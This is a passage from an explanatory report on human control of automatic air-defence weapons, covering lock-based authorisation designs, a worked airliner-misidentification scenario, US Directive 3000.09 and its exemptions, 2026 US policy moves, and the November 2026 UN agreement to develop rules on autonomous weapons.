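AULA includes a form of coded authorisation from outside the firing unit. For chosen classes of engagement, the plan can require separate approvals from, for example, a commander and a legal officer. Each approval supplies part of a digital credential, and the weapon cannot fire until it has the required parts. Like the permissive action links on nuclear weapons, this would stop a crew from acting alone.

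An army could require the code before every shot or once for a set period. If every shot needs a code, a battery cannot fire when its communications fail, as noted in the Tehran case. A launcher unlocked for a period could still fire if communications were jammed. But this arrangement might not have saved Flight 752, because commanders expected an American attack that night and could well have unlocked the launcher hours earlier.

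Blycha and colleagues describe a design for a lock that opens with a code, not one already fitted to a weapon. The other proposals mention no conventional air-defence battery that needs such a code to fire.

### What has been tested

Blycha and colleagues are running simulations on a supercomputer to compare the harm that AI agents cause with and without AULA. They have not yet published results or reported how much delay the checks add, which matters a great deal for a close-in gun. Their worked military example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone, and they have left lethal weapons to a later paper.

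Devitt reports no trial of a directive, but points to a wargaming tool that feeds players inaccurate sensor readings and delayed messages. A similar tool could show a commander how a directive would work when the radar picture was wrong. The wargaming tool still needed development before anyone could validate it.

| Design | Who authorises | For how long | What stops the machine | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
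| Weapons control status | The commander who sets it | Until the order changes | A crew that obeys the order | In use with crews; a proposal for autonomous weapons |
| Devitt's directive | The commander who signs it | The period in the directive | Programmed limits, with no stated lock | On paper |
| Deveraux's framework | A level of command that depends on the weapon | The period in the mission order | Programmed limits and sometimes an operator | On paper |
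| Amoroso and Tamburrini's level 4 | States by treaty, then the military user | While an operator supervises | The operator's veto | Supervised systems in service; treaty rules on paper |
| AULA | The officer who approves the plan, with others if required | The period in the plan | A chip that refuses the act | Simulations under way |

### An airliner enters the zone

Suppose the commander of a battery near an air corridor expects cruise missiles. The commander authorises automatic fire from 14:00 to 14:30 at anything within 20 kilometres that is below 1,000 metres and faster than 200 metres a second. At 14:20 an airliner with a dead transponder strays into the zone. It is flying at 150 metres a second and descending through 3,000 metres.

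This example assumes that, under an advance control directive, the crew enters these limits as ordinary settings and can change them. Under AULA, the chip holds the limits. The numbers are invented, and the table shows what each design would do.

| What happens | Advance control directive | AULA |
|---|---|---|
| The radar measures the airliner correctly | Holds fire | Holds fire |
| A worried operator removes the height and speed limits | May fire | Refuses |
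| The radar shows the airliner at 800 metres and 220 metres a second | Fires | Fires |
| A real missile arrives at 14:31 and nobody has renewed the authority | Fires if the crew has left the system on | Refuses |

In the first case, the dead transponder makes no difference because the limits do not depend on IFF. The airliner is too high and too slow to be a permitted target. If the commander had authorised fire at anything that failed to answer an IFF query, both designs would have shot it down. The choice of limits therefore matters more here than the method of enforcing them.

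The chip helps if the crew breaks the rules, but in the last case it blocks a launch against a threat because the authority has expired. In the third case neither design protects the airliner, because the radar has reported a target that fits the limits, perhaps after mixing up the airliner's echoes with those of a fighter below it.

The time limit does not help the airliner much either, because the airliner can cross the 40-kilometre-wide zone in under five minutes. If air traffic control warns the commander at 14:20 but the link to the battery is down, the battery will keep its authority for another ten minutes. AULA could require the battery to contact headquarters every minute or lose its authority. That would protect the airliner better, but an enemy could then disarm the battery by jamming the link for a minute.

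A better limit would depend on the time left to decide. Suppose the battery must stop a target at least 5 kilometres away, and its interceptor needs 5 seconds to get there. The false track, first seen at 20 kilometres and apparently moving at 220 metres a second, leaves about 63 seconds to decide, which is enough time to ask air traffic control about a missing airliner. A missile that appeared from behind a hill at 8 kilometres, flying at the same speed, would leave only 9 seconds. The commander could therefore authorise automatic fire only when fewer than 15 seconds remained, and require a person's approval the rest of the time. None of the designs rules this out, and it would limit advance authority to the cases that justify it.

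### The blank cheque

Critics worry that a commander who authorises fire in advance is giving open-ended approval. The machine may fire later in circumstances the commander did not foresee, and the earlier approval makes it look as though a person decided. Amoroso and Tamburrini make a similar objection to the Dutch proposal, that control ending at the planning stage cannot respond when civilians arrive.

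Deveraux replies that a policy giving commanders authority to release a weapon does not have to give them "carte blanche", because it can also restrict the targets, the area and the time. Commanders would also have to answer for mistakes, and the Pentagon could keep a database of mishaps like the one it keeps for aviation safety. Devitt adds that investigators could compare what the machine did with what the commander signed. A commander who had received only partial information would not be fully responsible, so the people supplying that information would have a reason to be thorough.

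Authorising a battery in advance does not give it a blank cheque if the limits are narrow, such as half an hour against low, fast targets, and someone outside the unit can see them. But the commanders who want protection from missiles would also write the limits, and during a long alert they would be under pressure to renew the authority without much thought. Suppose that 20 airliners an hour pass through the battery's zone, and that the system would wrongly fire at one in 10,000. A single half-hour authority exposes 10 airliners, so the chance of the system firing at one is about 1 in 1,000. Renewing it every half hour around the clock exposes 480 airliners a day and raises the chance to almost 5% a day.

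## US policy and UN negotiations on defensive autonomous weapons

Published American policy deals mostly with how the Pentagon designs, tests and approves a weapon. It does not limit how often a commander may later renew a battery's authority to fire automatically. The main document, Directive 3000.09, is an internal policy that the Pentagon can rewrite or waive. Since 2014, governments have been discussing international rules for weapons that choose their own targets, and in November 2026 they agreed to begin drafting some.

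The law of war already requires any army that uses such a weapon to distinguish military targets from civilians and to do what is feasible to check a target before firing. But no treaty specifies how much of that checking a machine may do, so that is left to national policy.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public version of the directive, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose targets and attack them by itself after someone has switched it on. A weapon still counts as autonomous if a supervising operator can override it, so a Phalanx gun or a Patriot battery in automatic mode qualifies, even though its software is decades older than modern AI.

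In a semi-autonomous system, an operator has to select the individual target or a specific group, such as one flight of enemy aircraft, and not just a type of aircraft. A homing missile counts as semi-autonomous if crews use it in a way that makes its seeker likely to find only the chosen target. The Patriot interceptor that hit Nathan White's F/A-18 in 2003 shows why that condition matters.

Both kinds of system must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The original directive, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), had the same wording, and neither version explains what level is appropriate. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clarify this, and the Arms Control Association also noted the omission. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that changing the phrase would have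 been very significant because American diplomats had made it central to their position at the UN.

The vagueness is useful to the Pentagon because air-defence systems leave different amounts of time to decide. The appropriate level of human judgment might be approval of each launch for a commander with 14 minutes to stop a long-range missile, and the decision to switch the gun on for a gun that fires within six seconds. The clause is also a design requirement, so engineers have to leave room for human judgment, but nobody has to exercise it at the moment of firing.

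The Pentagon's more specific design rules require a system to complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator. Devitt's advance control directives set similar limits, but the Pentagon does not require a lock to enforce them. The controls must also show operators which actions the system will take by itself and give clear feedback on its status. A display that met this last requirement should have shown the crew of the Gettysburg that the ship's IFF equipment was failing.

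### Testing without a pass mark

However the Pentagon buys them, autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must go through realistic tests against opponents who adapt. The armed services must check that later software changes have not weakened critical safety features. They must also watch for changes in a system's surroundings that call for more testing, such as a counter-drone laser's move from a desert to a city.

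The tests have to provide "sufficient confidence" that the system will work as expected, but the directive sets no number. It also calls for unintended engagements to fall to "acceptable levels", which it says does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging a target. That is sensible, but someone else must still decide what is acceptable. The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Without such a threshold, one official could accept 300 trials without a failure while another insisted on 30,000.

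The Pentagon's operational test office, which Hegseth cut by about half in 2025, is responsible for much of this work. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

There is also some evidence that AI projects do not always follow Pentagon guidelines. In October 2026 the GAO published a survey of officials working on ten military AI projects, including tools that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four of the ten projects said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use. The office that helps teach these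 guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

The ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, some were at an early stage, and the report does not single out air defence. The principles come from a memo and are not binding. But Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it would be worrying if a developer of such a weapon answered "don't know".

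### Who approves a new weapon

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. Two are under secretaries, civilians whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. The third is the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is a general or admiral.

| Decision | Who makes it | Civilian? | What it covers |
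|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before development | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman | Two of three | A type of weapon |
| Approval before entering service | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman | Two of three | A type of weapon |
| Waiver of the senior review | Deputy secretary of defense | Yes | A type of weapon |
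| Switching to automatic mode | Military commander or crew | No | A place and a period |
| Stopping a shot | Operator | No | One target |

The senior officials check that the design allows for human judgment, takes account of the danger to "non-targets", and keeps engagements within the intended area and time. They also look at the legal review and the test plans or, later, the test results. This process gives civilians a real say in which weapons the armed forces use, but the officials do not authorise individual shots. One approval can cover every copy of a weapon for as long as it stays in service.

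A modified weapon needs a new review only if the changes take it outside what the officials originally approved. New algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures can do this.

When there is an urgent military need, any of the officials who carry out the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The waiver covers only the senior review, so the requirements for human judgment and testing still apply. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver.

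Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are. In 2023 a spokesperson said the Pentagon could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The directive also does not rule out any type of weapon, as Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision and a co-author of the nine-country experiment on automation bias, told reporters, according to Breaking Defense.

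### The exemption for defending bases and ships

Many air-defence systems do not need the senior review. The directive exempts an autonomous weapon if an operator supervises it, it engages only "materiel" targets (equipment rather than people), and it provides local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks". It must protect a base or other installation with people in it, a vehicle or ship with people aboard, or a deployed drone or uncrewed vessel. The weapon can be located away from what it protects if a network links them.

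Applied to some imaginary new systems, the directive would probably give these results:

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Battery that can fire only at targets its crew selects | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Automatic gun defending its own crewed ship, with an operator who can stop it | No | Supervised local defence |
| The same gun with no means of stopping it | Yes | No supervision |
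| Automatic battery some distance from the air base it defends | No | Networked defence of a staffed base |
| Automatic jammer that makes drones land harmlessly | No | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
| Interceptors in orbit that automatically defend a whole country | Probably | Hard to describe as "local" |

The last row would apply to Golden Dome at its fully automated setting. A commander also needs approval to use an exempt gun for anything outside the exemption.

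It is less clear whether "materiel" includes a crewed aircraft. On the most natural reading it does, because the weapon is aimed at the aircraft. The exemption would then cover a supervised battery that fires automatically at fighters. The Army is stricter with Patriot, whose crews may engage aircraft only in manual mode, but that rule comes from the Army's own manual.

An exempt weapon still needs testing, a legal review, trained operators and a design that allows for human judgment. Officials should also document the reason for the exemption before development and again before the weapon enters service. The case for exempting these weapons from the senior review is that armies have decades of experience with them and need them most when people are too slow to respond.

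However, this experience includes the two Patriot shootings of 2003. A new system that did Patriot's job in the same way would probably qualify for the exemption. Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for missiles. If senior officials had been required to sign a statement about the danger to non-targets, they might have asked what the Army was doing about this problem. But they might never have heard of the test results, or might have accepted the risk because they expected a heavier missile attack.

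The exemption also depends heavily on the operator. A supervised weapon must let the operator stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If a system fires six seconds after detecting a target, this may be possible only if the missile can be stopped in flight. The exemption assumes that the operator is able to supervise the weapon, so Hawley's argument that an inadequately trained crew makes a system automatic in practice applies here too.

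### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the US military approved a revised doctrine on how it chooses targets. The document is not classified, but the Pentagon has not released it. Bloomberg News obtained it and described it in a report that NDTV republished. According to a new chapter on the future of targeting, a person initiates actions in current systems, but these will give way to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter adds that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems.

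This changes less for air defence, which has long had automatic modes, than for other kinds of attack. The doctrine covers targeting in general, and a commander choosing a building or vehicle to attack often has hours to decide. The main justification for automatic air defence is that nobody has time to decide, and this will often not apply if AI starts those other attacks as well.

The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. An appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting adds that automation cannot replace human thinking or "proactive communications". Such communication was missing on the Vincennes, where nobody checked with the Sides.

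A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human was always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI did not select or strike targets by itself. This may be accurate if "AI" means recent machine-learning systems, but it is not true of Phalanx and Patriot in automatic mode, which rely on older software.

### The directive's missing update

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year. The new version must ensure that the armed forces adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It must also fit the memorandum's general policy of adopting AI faster while keeping it reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

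The memorandum defines controllability as being able to monitor a system and correct it as needed. A weapon with a human on the loop could meet that definition. The memorandum does not require a person to approve each engagement, and it does not repeat the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It keeps commanders accountable and gives officials 120 days to prepare standard methods for testing AI.

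The 90 days ended on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December. It may have missed the deadline or issued the update without releasing it. It published the 2012 and 2023 versions, so withholding this one would break with its past practice. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the best guide to American policy.

People outside the Pentagon have been arguing about what the update should contain. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported in June that Trump's order had put a fairly obscure document at the centre of the argument over military AI. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favoured updating the existing definitions and noted that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

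The Pentagon had also been in dispute with Anthropic, one of its suppliers, over who sets limits on the use of AI models. In January Hegseth required companies selling AI models to the department to accept "any lawful use" of them. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against it in February and March, as Liang describes. Trump's memorandum then required agencies to ensure that no company could disable or alter an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If suppliers cannot set their own limits, the directive matters more.

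On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write into law the Pentagon's requirements for senior review and human judgment. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more freedom, and in July it was unclear whether the Senate's language would survive. If it did, the Pentagon could no longer remove these rules on its own, just as it cannot change section 224 on missile defence.

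The Senate draft would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This might be the draft's most useful provision on false positives, because it would capture cases like the third jet that the Gettysburg targeted but did not fire at. A compulsory record of these cases would help show how often a system and its crew make such mistakes.

### From "meaningful human control" to a draft text

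The UN debate has used a different phrase, "meaningful human control", which Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, popularised in 2013. The group argued that a machine should not apply force without any human control, and that pressing a button just because a computer prompts it does not count as control. By its standard, people need enough information, time and power to be answerable for the attack. Judged this way, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the power to refuse but too little information, and perhaps too little time.

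The American phrase "human judgment" is easier to satisfy in air defence than "human control", which suggests that someone can still affect what the weapon does. A commander can exercise judgment hours before an attack by choosing where to put a gun and when to switch it on. Bode and Watts titled their study *Meaning-less Human Control*, a play on the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control", because air-defence crews often have so little control.

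Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. In 2019 they accepted a set of non-binding principles, including that people remain responsible for the use of autonomous weapons. A review conference in 2021 did little more than reaffirm the principles and send the subject back to a group of government experts. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that the United States wanted a non-binding text and said such a text would clarify what international law requires. Russia did not want to commit itself to limits in advance.

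The experts later began drafting a "rolling text", so called because the chair revised it after each round of talks. The May 2025 version called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combined the American term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control". It described the weapons as systems that identify or select a target and engage it without a person intervening in those tasks.

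A Phalanx in automatic mode and a rocket-defence system that fires without waiting for approval both fit that description. The term "context-appropriate" would allow lighter control over a gun that shoots down missiles above open sea than over a battery beside an airport, but it would not specify how light that control could be. Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposed treaty exceptions would be more precise because they state a level of control for each kind of task.

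### The agreement of 21 November 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states supported a General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal.

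On 16 November Russia objected to the agenda of the review conference in Geneva, demanding that the European Union and other observers speak only in one session at the end. The chair suspended the opening meeting. *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* (2026), an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, says that the delegates reached a compromise after four in the morning on 21 November, with help from Peru.

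The parties will spend 2027 and 2028 developing a text before deciding whether it should be binding. Some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. To diplomats, "negotiate" would have implied that a treaty was the goal. The conference president, Julien Thoni, said the discussions would clarify which weapons international humanitarian law can prohibit and which it can only regulate.

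Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed going further by negotiating a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons, restrict others, and keep people responsible for the use of force. About 100 states supported negotiating binding rules. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reported that Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

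The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this proposal, arguing that existing humanitarian law is enough. The argument has some force for air defence. The law already forbids a crew to attack an airliner deliberately, and the crews in the cases of mistaken identity believed they were firing at an attacker. A new treaty would not have corrected that belief. But existing law leaves each state to decide how carefully it tests a weapon and how it limits automatic fire, and a treaty could set common requirements for both.

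The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that target people directly. For other autonomous weapons, which would include most missile defences, it proposes limits on targets, area and period of operation, and an effective way to switch the weapon off.

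The Red Cross's restrictions are closer to American policy on this class of weapon than the argument in Geneva might suggest:

| For an automatic gun that defends a ship from missiles | Directive 3000.09 | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Is it allowed? | Yes, with no senior review | Yes, if its effects are predictable |
| Does a person approve each shot? | Not required | Not required |
| What may it attack? | Equipment, under the exemption | Only permitted kinds of target, not people |
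| Where and for how long? | As the commander intends | Within set limits |
| Can someone stop it? | An operator must be able to | There must be an effective way to deactivate it |
| Who can change the rules? | The Pentagon | The states that join the treaty |

The two approaches differ mainly in the last row and in how firmly their rules fix the area and time. Neither deals directly with a wrong label, such as an airliner marked as a missile. The Red Cross's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons might help if governments used it to set a maximum rate of wrongful engagements, but they would first have to agree on that rate and how to test for it.

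A binding protocol would apply only to the countries that accepted it, so the United States and Russia could take part in drafting one until 2028 and then stay out. Governments that want a treaty could also negotiate one outside the convention, where no single state could block it, as governments did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997. The United States and Russia never joined the landmine treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might influence the design of air defences built for sale to its members, but it would not bind the countries that operate many of the most advanced systems.

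### British plans

Britain's published policy resembles the wording of the UN draft. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That promise is looser than the ministry's 2014 statement that a person had to authorise weapons release even with Phalanx, because involvement can end well before a weapon fires.

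In November, Overton (2026) warned in *Autonomous military targeting*, an article for the charity Action on Armed Violence, that Britain's plans for autonomous targeting raised concerns about human control and civilian casualties. He also criticised the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, a government will struggle to tell whether more automation has led to more or fewer mistaken attacks.
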